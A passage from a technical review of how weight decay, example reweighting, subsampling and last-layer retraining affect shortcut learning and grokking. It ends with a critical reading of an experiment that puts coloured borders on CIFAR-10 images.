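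For linear models, Xu and colleagues show that example weights can change how fast gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction. Their bound on the distance from that direction falls like 1/log t for any weights, but it is smaller when the heavily weighted examples are the ones that determine the boundary. The weights can therefore affect the classifier for a long time without changing the direction it converges to. They also warn that a strong penalty restores the influence of the example weights but changes the margins too, so test accuracy may not improve.

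### How large λ has to be

Zhai and colleagues give a formula for linear regression that shows the scale involved. Suppose example i has a fixed weight q_i, the weights sum to one, and the penalty is (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the starting point. The solution is

w = w₀ + (XQXᵀ + λI)⁻¹XQ(Y − Xᵀw₀),

where the columns of X are the inputs, Y holds the labels and Q is the diagonal matrix of the q_i.

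If the inputs are perpendicular and have length one, and training starts from zero, the model's output on example i is q_i/(q_i + λ) times its label, where q_i is the example's weight and λ is the weight decay. Suppose there are 990 majority and 10 minority examples, with half the total weight on each group. Each majority example has a weight of about 0.0005 and each minority example 0.05. At λ = 10⁻⁶, the output is more than 99% of the label on every example, so the example weights hardly matter. At λ = 0.001, it is 34% of the label on majority examples and 98% on minority examples. Reweighting starts to matter here when λ is comparable to the smallest example weight.

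For classification, Zhai and colleagues state the condition in terms of the training loss. Their theorem covers very wide networks trained for a long time with the logistic loss, a small learning rate and a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. The example weights must settle at positive values. If the training loss ends up below ε, with ε < 1/4, the network predicts the same class as a fixed maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier's output is larger in size than

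C/√(−log 2ε),

where C is a constant. A penalty too weak to raise the training loss therefore leaves little room for reweighting to change confident predictions. But the threshold falls slowly. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ only about halves it, so test points near the boundary could still depend on the example weights at quite a low training loss.

Weight decay can require a high training loss to change the solution, as the earlier illustration with a small core feature shows. There, the core feature has size 0.1, the shortcut has size 1, and 10 of the 1,000 examples are minority examples. As λ approaches zero, the separator gets new minority examples wrong. With the logistic loss, half the total weight on each group and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the reweighted classifier gets them right only if λ is above about 0.36. Its average training loss is then at least 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of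 a classifier that always outputs zero. Even with a penalty this strong, its training accuracy is still 100%, because the core feature is never wrong.

Under such a strong penalty, the model's weight on each input is roughly proportional to that input's average product with the label, computed using the example weights. Under reweighting, this average is zero for the shortcut, because the examples where it agrees with the label carry half the total example weight and those where it disagrees carry the other half. Under ERM, the average is 0.98 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the core feature. A strong penalty therefore removes the shortcut under reweighting but strengthens it under ERM, which is consistent with ERM's failure at every λ in the Waterbirds sweep.

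In this example, strong decay helps because the penalty keeps the model from fitting the training data closely, so the example weights affect the result again. Selecting the perfect fit with the smallest norm would not help, because that solution relies on the shortcut.

A different loss can preserve the influence of example weights without a large λ. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof that this works for linear classifiers if the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. Under a loss of 1/z², multiplying an example's loss by 100 is equivalent to dividing its margin z by 10, however large the margins become. Under the logistic loss, it only lowers the margin by a fixed amount, which matters less as margins grow.

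### Deleting majority examples

Subsampling randomly discards examples from every group except the smallest until all groups are equal in size. This leaves 3.4% of the CelebA training set and less than 5% of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had lower average and worst-group error when trained with subsampling, but higher worst-group error when trained with reweighting.

| Method on CelebA | Model | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
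|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, all data | Narrow | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampling | Wide | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Both methods lower average accuracy. ERM on the full dataset had an average error of 4.6% at width 96, though it misclassified more than half of its worst group.

Deletion works when reweighting doesn't because it changes the group proportions. If the core feature is noisy, deleting most of the majority group lowers the norm of a separator that uses that feature, because it has fewer examples to memorize. A separator that uses the shortcut still has to memorize the whole minority group. Reweighting doesn't change the norm of either separator.

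In the illustration with a small core feature, subsampling leaves ten majority and ten minority examples. Any weight on the shortcut now raises ten margins and lowers the other ten by the same amount, so it no longer reduces the memorization needed. The minimum-norm separator gives the shortcut no weight and classifies new examples from both groups correctly, with a score of 0.17. The remaining five sixths of each training margin come from memorized noise.

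This also explains why λ has little effect. In the balanced subset, the shortcut doesn't predict the label or offer a saving in norm, so neither a strong nor a weak penalty favours it. In practice, a small subset can still contain accidental correlations.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same contrast with classes. Removing some of the cat or dog images from the training set changed how a network classified test images, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss did not undo the change. They suggest subsampling as an alternative to weighting when the dataset is large enough.

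### Tuning λ with a few group labels

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* finds that subsampling and reweighting perform about as well as more elaborate methods. They are also faster to train and add no settings beyond those of ERM. But those settings already include λ and the number of epochs, and the same study finds that group labels matter most when choosing between models, so balancing can still depend on a validation set with group labels.

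Results from Kulynych and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. The table first gives test accuracy on blond men, the worst group in CelebA, after 50 epochs without regularization. It then gives worst-group accuracy for the tuned runs, for which Kulynych and colleagues used validation data to choose the stopping time and λ from 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Balanced sampling draws examples from small groups more often instead of giving them more weight in the loss.

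| Method | No regularization | Tuned λ and stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42% | 73.0% |
| Balanced sampling | 38% | 82.4% |
| Reweighting | 49% | 89.0% |

Without regularization, the two balancing methods were within seven points of ERM, and one of them did worse. With tuning, both did clearly better. The tuned figures average three random splits of the data, but each tuning choice still depends on a small group. The standard validation set has only 182 blond men, so a five-point difference is about nine photographs.

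Because λ and the stopping time changed together, the table doesn't show that strong decay was necessary. Early stopping alone can produce much of such a gain. With a ResNet50 and λ fixed at 0.0001, stopping early instead of training fully raised the worst-group accuracy of balanced sampling from 49.1% to 83.7% on CelebA and from 67.7% to 77.4% on Waterbirds. These methods seem to need a limit on how closely the network fits the training data, and strong decay is one way to provide it.

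*Just Train Twice* (2021) is for cases where the training examples have no group labels. It trains a regularized ERM model, then trains another model with more weight on the training examples that the first one misclassified. If the first model fitted every training example, there would be no mistakes to find, so its fit must be limited, either by weight decay or by early stopping. The final model uses reweighting, so the effect of its example weights can fade in the same way. If group labels are available for a much smaller validation set, that set can guide the choice of λ and the other settings.

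### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, starts from an ordinary ERM network. It freezes every layer except the last and fits a new logistic regression to the network's features on a group-balanced held-out set. This can work only if the network has learned the core feature alongside the shortcut.

With a ResNet50 trained at λ = 0.0001, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 44.0% to 89.4% on CelebA, so neither result required strong weight decay in the original network. Retraining does use an L1 penalty on the new layer, and the strength of that penalty has to be tuned. The 2026 whitening experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the scaling of the features may matter too. The held-out examples also need group labels, because they form the balanced training set for the new layer.

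Held-out data matters because the network may have memorized its own minority training examples. A new last layer would then classify those examples easily even if the features behind them were useless on other data. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) applies this idea by training the features on one part of the data and the last layer on another. Its only hyperparameter sets how much of the labelled data goes to each part. The method consistently compared well with group DRO, which Nguyen describes as prone to overfitting small groups and therefore in need of strong regularization.

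Changing the weight decay λ in the original network can affect ERM accuracy and the quality of the features differently. On CelebA, a ResNet50 trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of seven settings between 0 and 0.01, about five points below the best, but the highest after last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, zero decay was also close to the best setting after retraining. Decay seems to have reduced how much the original last layer used the shortcut, without improving the features beneath it. But on satellite images and chest X-rays, some decay appears to have improved the features.

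Much stronger decay damaged BERT's features on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the original model and for two retrained last layers, one that predicts the label and one that predicts whether a negation word is present.

| λ | ERM, label | Retrained, label | Retrained, negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
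| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 3, the shortcut became easier to read from the features and the label became harder. This would be expected if detecting a negation word takes smaller weights than judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the experiment didn't compare the norms of the two solutions, and strong decay may also have favoured the shortcut by erasing the pretrained knowledge of language that the harder task requires. The runs used AdamW, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell linearly over five epochs. If each step shrinks the weights by the fraction ηλ, decay alone would remove about 62% of each pretrained weight at λ = 3 and 96% at λ = 10. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI from random weights, without decay, showed a similar imbalance after retraining, with 94.9% for negation and 45.4% for the label.

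## Modular arithmetic: weight decay replaces memorization with a general rule

Researchers have measured the norms of the competing solutions in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, which nobody did in the bird, face and text experiments. In these networks, the intended solution competes with memorization instead of a shortcut, and it has the lower norm once there are enough training examples.

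Addition modulo a prime p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113² = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that networks on such tasks can fit the training examples while staying at chance on test examples, then generalize perfectly much later. They named this delayed jump grokking and found that it takes more training on smaller datasets. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, using AdamW with λ = 1. Training accuracy quickly reached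 100%, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

### The general rule adds angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how their trained network computes its answers. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is a frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines for a and b into those of the summed angle, and gives each possible answer c a score close to

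Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over a few frequencies. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the two closest wrong answers score 0.998. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

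Knowing the frequencies also made it possible to track the rule during training. The rule developed steadily while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorized part of the solution.

### Why memorization needs more norm as the data grow

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain this replacement by comparing each solution's efficiency, which is how much output it produces for a given weight norm. Their argument has four steps.

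1. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs still lower the loss, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Training settles where these two pressures balance.
2. If two solutions both fit the data, shifting norm from the less efficient one to the more efficient one can lower the penalty without raising the loss.
3. A new training example requires no extra norm from a solution that already gets it right. The general rule gets every example right, so its norm doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Memorization needs extra norm for nearly every new example.
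4. Memorization is therefore more efficient on very small datasets, and the rule is more efficient on large ones. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size.

In the earlier illustration with a small core feature, the core solution likewise had a fixed norm, and each memorized example added an extra amount.

For the delay to occur, the rule must be more efficient than memorization, and training must strengthen it more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one for each solution. When the rule had half the norm of memorization but grew more slowly, test loss fell late. When the rule had twice the norm, test loss never fell. When both grew at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. Why real networks learn the rule more slowly remains an open question.

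They then measured the norms in transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To measure memorization, they used networks trained on random labels, which no rule can fit. To measure the rule, they used networks trained on large datasets, after checking that the angle-based scores made up more than 95% of the output's size. At equal output, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the number of examples, but the norm of the rule-based networks did not.

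This is much more direct evidence about norms than the image experiments provide. But it comes from comparing separate networks, and the norms varied considerably with the random seed. At the extremes, some memorizing networks were more efficient than rule-based ones.

### Returning to memorization on less data

The same argument predicts that weight decay can also replace the general rule with memorization. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all 12,769 pairs until it had learned the rule, then continued training on only a subset of those pairs. The rule still fitted every remaining example, but when the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking.

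Test accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of subset sizes, and this range was the same for every λ tested. The theory predicts this, because λ changes the strength of the pressure toward the more efficient solution but not which solution is more efficient. Many of the nine other tasks tested showed similar drops.

The critical size varies with the network's starting weights, however. One network that started from random weights levelled off at about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to that level only when trained further on as few as 800 to 1,000. If training always found the solution with the smallest norm, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that the starting weights and the course of training affect which version of each solution the network finds.

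### An early bias and a late one

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that a delayed and sudden change of solution can occur. Their theorem covers networks whose output grows as a fixed power of the scale of the weights. The weights start at a large scale A, the initial output is zero, and λ is small. For binary classification and any constant c between 0 and 1, as A grows:

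- at time (1 − c)·log(A)/λ, the network classifies like a maximum-margin linear classifier on the features it had at the start;
- at some point between log(A)/λ and (1 + c)·log(A)/λ, the direction of its weights comes close to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm with margin at least one.

The timing depends on how fast weight decay shrinks the weights. Early in training, their scale falls like A·e^(−λt). While the weights are large, a tiny relative change in them is enough to fit the data, so the features stay almost fixed. Around t = log(A)/λ, the scale has fallen to about 1, and the features must change to fit the data. This change is sudden relative to the time before it, because c can be as small as we like.

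Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, with λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.002. It fitted the training data within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped at around ten million. At these settings, weight decay alone takes five million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e (about 2.7). Larger starting weights or a smaller λ delayed the jump.

The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and smooth activation functions, and a solution that satisfies first-order conditions need not have the smallest norm. Nor does the theorem imply that the late solution generalizes better. To show this, the researchers used a network that computes

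f(x) = Σ_i (u_i² − v_i²)·x_i.

To give input i a weight of 4, this network needs u_i = 2, which adds 4 to the squared norm, whereas a single parameter equal to 4 would add 16. Minimizing the squared norm of u and v therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs, which favours using few inputs.

The network first failed to generalize and then jumped to 100% test accuracy when the label depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs. When the label instead depended on a random combination of all inputs, with a wide gap between the classes, test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. Both experiments used the same type of network, but the bias toward low-norm solutions late in training helped only on the first task.

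### How λ sets the waiting time

According to this theorem and the earlier one by Boursier and colleagues, the delay should be roughly proportional to 1/λ. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) tested a range of λ on transformers that learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together. The table gives the number of steps until test accuracy reached 90%, averaged over three random seeds.

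| λ | Addition | Multiplication | λ × steps for addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,133 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 16,200 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 28,267 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 45,067 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 98,833 | 9,800 |
| 0 | Not reached | Not reached | – |

Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the product of λ and the number of steps changes by about 20%, so the delay is roughly inversely proportional to λ. With a third task added, x² + y² modulo 97, networks at λ = 0.1 needed between 146,000 and 232,000 steps to generalize. The runs at λ = 0 lasted at most 250,000 steps, so they don't rule out generalization with longer training.

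In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained a grid of 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, varying the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. The time to generalization was inversely proportional to ηλ. When decay was too strong, networks failed to generalize or even to fit the training data.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found that the time to generalization fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2, but training collapsed at λ = 10. Verma also estimated a threshold near λ = 0.016, below which networks rarely generalized. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also describes a weight decay threshold for the Fourier-based solution to form. When training time is limited, such a threshold may partly reflect the 1/λ delay, because training may end before networks below the threshold generalize.

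These sweeps show that weight decay controls the timing, but they provide less evidence about the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can have the same 1/(ηλ) delay. They also propose a different role for decay, in which it prevents an exact fit under squared loss and the small remaining errors cause the useful features to keep growing. Xu and Verma's transformers also contain normalization layers, in which decay raises the effective learning rate. The evidence that the norm determines which of the two solutions the network learns comes mainly from Varma and colleagues' measurements and their ungrokking experiment.

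### A low norm can mean many copies

Continued weight decay can make a network's general solution less compact. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and tracked the part of their internal activity that the task depends on. The networks generalized after about 800 epochs. As training continued with weight decay up to 20,000 epochs, this part grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies the networks used approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had generalized, the solution stayed compact.

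The reason is that the squared norm falls when several equivalent parts share the work. Let α_k be the strength of frequency k and ψ_k = 1 − cos(2πk/p) its contribution to the margin per unit of strength. If each frequency uses separate weights, training approximately solves

minimize Σ_k α_k² subject to Σ_k α_k·ψ_k ≥ δ,

where δ is the required margin. At the minimum, α_k is proportional to ψ_k, so every frequency is active. For p = 53, this solution has about a tenth of the squared norm of the best single frequency. Ridge regression splits weight between correlated variables for the same reason. Sharing the work would also lower the norm of a shortcut that many inputs carry.

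### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization, and neither did Xu. Other networks do generalize late without weight decay (λ = 0), and Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the failures at λ = 0 to rounding errors. After the network fits the training data perfectly, the gradient mostly scales up the outputs, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So once the right answer's score exceeds all the others by about 16, the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer are both exactly zero. Learning can then stop before the network finds the rule.

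Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. Their networks then grokked without weight decay (λ = 0), while the weight norm rose substantially. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while the norm rose.

These results refute the idea that the norm has to fall, but not the efficiency argument, which concerns the norm needed for a given output. A network's norm can grow while its margin relative to that norm improves, as happens when plain gradient descent moves toward the maximum-margin direction. Lyu and colleagues observed a very slow version of this in their two-layer network at λ = 0. They increased the learning rate as the loss fell, and test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between roughly 10^100 and 10^10,000 units of training time. This explanation doesn't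 clearly extend to Prieto and colleagues' modified loss, which falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that a simple model can grok without weight decay. The input contains a core feature, equal to the label y times a small constant ε, and d random features that carry no information about the label. The model multiplies the core feature by the product of two weights, uv, and each random feature by a single weight. The random features quickly fit most of the training labels. If there are fewer random features than training examples, they can't fit every label exactly, and the remaining error slowly increases the weight on the core feature. With 400 training examples, 360 random features, ε = 0.01 and no weight decay (λ = 0), test accuracy eventually reached 100%. If there are more random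 features than training examples, the predicted test accuracy is at chance.

Weight decay can even prevent generalization in this model. A core contribution of size θ requires a penalty of at least λθ/ε, which is 100λθ at ε = 0.01. With that ε and λ = 0.001, test accuracy never reached the 95% target. At ε = 0.1, it reached the target for every λ tested.

Gning and Dohmatob also cite earlier demonstrations of grokking without regularization, by Gromov and by Kumar and colleagues in shallow networks trained with squared error, and by Levi and colleagues in linear models. Together with the new proof, these demonstrations show that weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in general. In the arithmetic experiments, decay mainly shortens the delay before generalization, often by enough that the network generalizes within a practical training run. Varma and colleagues speculate that decay adds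 to a similar, weaker pressure from gradient descent itself.

### Why a shortcut is harder to displace and to detect

The norm needed for memorization grows with almost every new example, whereas the norm of a shortcut solution grows only with the minority examples. In the linear illustration, the core solution had the smaller norm once there were 25 minority examples, which takes 500 training examples at ρ = 0.95 and 2,500 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 there are no minority examples to memorize, so more data never increases the shortcut's norm. Any attempt to extend the arithmetic mechanism to image shortcuts, such as coloured borders on CIFAR-10 photographs, has to account for this difference.

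Memorization is also easy to detect because it fails on all new data. A network that has only memorized sums modulo 113 gets less than 1% of new pairs right, no better than guessing. By contrast, if weight decay replaced a shortcut at ρ = 0.95 with the core feature, ordinary test accuracy could rise only from about 95% to 100%, even if accuracy on the minority groups rose from 0% to 100%.

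## CIFAR-10 with coloured borders: a test of the norm explanation on images

Khanh and Hoa (2026) apply the norm explanation of grokking to image shortcuts. They propose that a network first learns a shortcut solution with large weights, and that weight decay then slowly moves it to a smaller-weight solution that uses the core feature. They call this a norm-hierarchy transition. In their main test, they put coloured borders on CIFAR-10 photographs. They also trained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA.

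### The delay law and the three regimes

The theory assumes that two kinds of solution fit the training data perfectly: shortcut solutions with squared norm V_sc, and core solutions with a smaller squared norm V_st (the "st" is for "structured"). It also assumes that training reaches a shortcut solution first. With learning rate η, the time until the network reaches a core solution is then, up to a constant factor,

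T = log(V_sc/V_st)/(ηλ).

The proof tracks only the norm. Khanh and Hoa assume that the gradient of the training loss is zero at a perfect fit, so each SGD step consists of shrinkage plus random noise from the choice of batch. This multiplies the expected squared norm by at most 1 − ηλ and adds a small constant. If the noise is small, the squared norm falls exponentially from V_sc and reaches V_st after about T steps. A matching lower bound holds if no step shrinks the squared norm by more than a fixed multiple of ηλ.

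If the shortcut solution has three times the squared norm of the core solution and η = 0.001, the law gives about 11,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and 110,000 at λ = 0.01. A ratio of nine instead of three would only double these step counts.

Khanh and Hoa predict three regimes. Under weak decay, the norm keeps growing and the network still relies on the shortcut when training ends. Under intermediate decay, the norm peaks and then falls, and the network switches to the core feature after a delay. Under strong decay, the norm stays small from the start and the network learns little.

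The law is best supported in modular arithmetic. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 97. Over ten runs, the squared norm averaged about 3,700 when the networks had memorized the training data and about 300 after they generalized. The delay between the two averaged 1,000 steps, while the law gives 1,251 when calculated from the norms and shrinkage rates of the same runs. The squared norm fell by a fraction of about 0.0014 per step, which is slower than the roughly 2ηλ, or 0.002, expected from weight decay alone. The paper describes the measured rate as faster than weight decay alone because it compares it with ηλ, which was 0.001.

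### What a falling norm leaves open

The contraction argument shows that the squared norm reaches V_st, but not that the network reaches a core solution. A shortcut network with all its weights scaled down can have the same squared norm. In the earlier linear illustration with 30 minority examples, the core feature alone requires a squared norm of 100, and the shortcut plus memorization requires 121. Multiplying every weight of the shortcut classifier by 0.91 reduces its squared norm to 100. The scaled classifier still gets every new minority example wrong, and its training margins shrink only from 1 to 0.91.

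In real training, the loss gradient would push those margins back up, which might move the network towards a solution that needs less norm. The proof removes this push by setting the gradient to zero. Nothing in the argument then stops the norm at V_st, and decay would shrink it to the level of the noise. Boursier and colleagues prove that the network stays among the best fits while the norm falls, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that it reaches the smallest norm. A proof of the switch would have to show that this path through the best fits leads from the shortcut to the core feature.

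Networks also don't need to reach a particular norm to generalize. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured the norm at which small networks without normalization generalized on addition modulo 59. They then trained more networks, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The networks generalized at every level tested on this task, but over most of the range each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took. The median time was 1,492 steps at 15% below the measured norm, 4,077 at the measured norm and 27,925 at 30% above it.

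Most of this effect seems to come from the size of the network's outputs. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) reports that with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, holding the norm 15% higher raised the time to generalization from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Keeping the higher norm but dividing the outputs by 1.5 before computing the loss cut the time to 4,700 steps. Restoring the original output scale removed 83% of the extra delay on addition modulo 59 and 89% modulo 97. So even in arithmetic, where the norm explanation works best, a link between norm and timing doesn't show that the norm is the cause.

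### Coloured borders at different strengths of decay

Khanh and Hoa gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own border colour. In training, an image's border has the colour of its class with probability ρ and a random wrong colour otherwise. The border is four pixels wide and covers 44% of the 32-by-32 image. At ρ = 0.95, about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images have the wrong border colour.

The main network has six convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and an output layer. It has no normalization. Khanh and Hoa trained it for 200 epochs with AdamW, then measured its accuracy on photographs without borders. These are the results at ρ = 0.95:

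| Decay | λ | Squared norm during training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001–0.01 | Grows throughout | 58–69% |
| Intermediate | 0.05–0.3 | Peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| Strong | 0.5–1.0 | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The norms follow the three predicted patterns, but the accuracies don't. Networks with weak decay should have relied most on the border, yet they did at least as well without it as networks with intermediate decay. The figure caption conflicts with these numbers, since it puts peak accuracy, about 58%, in the intermediate regime. If the numbers in the text are right, the main experiment contradicts the claim that intermediate decay helps the network use the object.

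The length of training makes the weak-decay results harder to reconcile with the theory. With batches of 256, 200 epochs are about 39,000 steps, and the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 over the run. Summed over all steps, ηλ is about 0.2 at λ = 0.01 and 0.02 at λ = 0.001. Under the delay law, ignoring constant factors, a network can switch within the run at λ = 0.01 only if V_sc is less than about 1.2 times V_st. For most norm ratios, these networks should therefore not have had time to switch. They still recognized many objects, so a network can apparently learn the core feature alongside the shortcut without its norm falling first.

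Khanh and Hoa acknowledge that the predicted 1/λ delay did not appear on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the total norm mixes the weights used for the shortcut with those used for the core feature, and that a future test should separate them.

The poor results under strong decay are easier to explain. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that a weight penalty applies to relevant and irrelevant features alike, so a penalty strong enough to suppress a shortcut also makes the core feature harder to learn.

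Most settings apparently had only one run. Khanh and Hoa list 13 runs for these experiments, which matches one run for each of seven values of λ and three further values of ρ, plus three extra seeds at λ = 0.1. However, some captions mention averages over three or four seeds. Four seeds at λ = 0.1 gave a mean accuracy of 58.5% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A later run of the same network at the same λ gave 61.6%, so a difference of a few points between single runs means little.

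### Stronger correlations and the size of the norm gap

At λ = 0.1, accuracy without borders fell from 78.2% at ρ = 0.5 to 74.8% at ρ = 0.8, 58.5% at ρ = 0.95 and 10.2% (chance level for ten classes) at ρ = 1.0. Khanh and Hoa interpret this as support for their theory, arguing that a stronger correlation widens the gap between V_sc and V_st and so delays the switch.

The number of images to memorize suggests the opposite, because a higher ρ leaves fewer exceptions and so lowers the norm of the shortcut solution. At ρ = 1.0 the shortcut almost certainly has the lower norm, so weight decay would preserve it however long training lasted. The fall in accuracy is compatible with a norm explanation, but not with the version in which the gap grows with ρ. We would also expect the fall from ERM without any preference for small norms, because at ρ = 1.0 the object gives no information about the label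 that the border doesn't already give.

Accuracy on images without borders is an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on borders. Removing the border changes every image, so accuracy can fall even on images the network classifies by the object. A network can also do well when the border is missing but follow it when it conflicts with the object. Khanh and Hoa's separate measure of shortcut reliance was 0.7 at both ρ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.95, even though accuracy without borders differed by 16 points. Test images with the wrong border colour would show directly whether the network follows the border or the object, as the minority groups do for background and bird in Waterbirds.

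### Does the output layer lose the shortcut first?

Khanh and Hoa also propose that the switch begins at the output layer and moves back towards the input. In their analysis, a layer's squared norm shrinks faster when the layer encodes more of the shortcut. They argue that using the border requires only a linear step at the output, so that layer's norm should shrink fastest. At λ = 0.1, the output layer's squared norm fell 45% from its peak, compared with 31% for the first layer.

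This is weak evidence about which layers encode the shortcut. The output layer receives features averaged over the whole image, so earlier layers have to detect the border colour before the output layer can use it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained parts of vision networks on data with and without shortcuts and found that no single layer was responsible. Earlier blocks typically contributed more to encoding the shortcut, while later blocks contributed more to losing the core feature.

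The reported norms are also inconsistent. According to one caption, the total norm at λ = 0.1 grew throughout training. But if every layer peaks and then loses at least 31% of its squared norm, the total must fall late in training. On CelebA, the ratio of the output layer's norm to the first layer's norm rose from 0.65 to 2.33 as λ increased, so stronger decay reduced the first layer's norm proportionally more. Khanh and Hoa count this rising ratio as confirmation too, although on CIFAR-10 they took a falling ratio as the sign of the switch.

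### Batch normalization, group normalization and neither

Khanh and Hoa then repeated the border experiment with ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at ρ = 0.95. The table gives accuracy without borders.

| Normalization | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| Batch normalization | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Group normalization | – | 50.5% | – |

The theory's best result on images comes from the network without normalization, where the scale of the weights affects the output. Its accuracy rose by almost ten points as λ increased from 0.01 to 0.1. That rise is large compared with the variation between seeds in the smaller network, but the comparison of architectures at λ = 0.1 used a single seed.

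Even so, the gain may have nothing to do with the border, because moderate decay could simply make a network better at recognizing objects. On Tiny-ImageNet, a photograph dataset with no planted shortcut, D'Angelo and colleagues also found that ResNet18's test error was lowest at an intermediate value of ηλ. Decay could also act on the shortcut through gradient noise, which they argue it maintains under SGD. Mirzaie et al. (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, report that SGD lowers reliance on shortcuts, whereas gradient descent on the full dataset doesn't and may even increase it. Khanh and Hoa used AdamW rather than SGD, so the gradient noise explanation is also uncertain here.

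With batch normalization, accuracy changed much less, as we would expect from scale invariance. At λ = 1.0 the squared norm fell by 97%, but accuracy was only 3.4 points below its best value. Without normalization, the same λ lowered accuracy by 20 points.

Khanh and Hoa argue instead that batch normalization strengthens decay on high-variance channels, which they take to be the ones that encode the shortcut. A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes. But rescaling the weights that feed a normalized channel doesn't change its normalized output, so decay on them mainly raises the effective learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) tested this by training a batch-normalized network without decay and rescaling each layer after every epoch to the norm it had in a network with decay. This reproduced nearly all of the benefit of weight decay.

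Group normalization is the most puzzling case. The network's squared norm fell by 67%, almost the same as the 66% with batch normalization, but accuracy was 28 points lower. Khanh and Hoa conclude that a falling norm is necessary for the switch but not sufficient. The comparison can't establish either claim. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) notes that scale invariance also holds under other normalization schemes, so the total norm gives little information about what either network computes.

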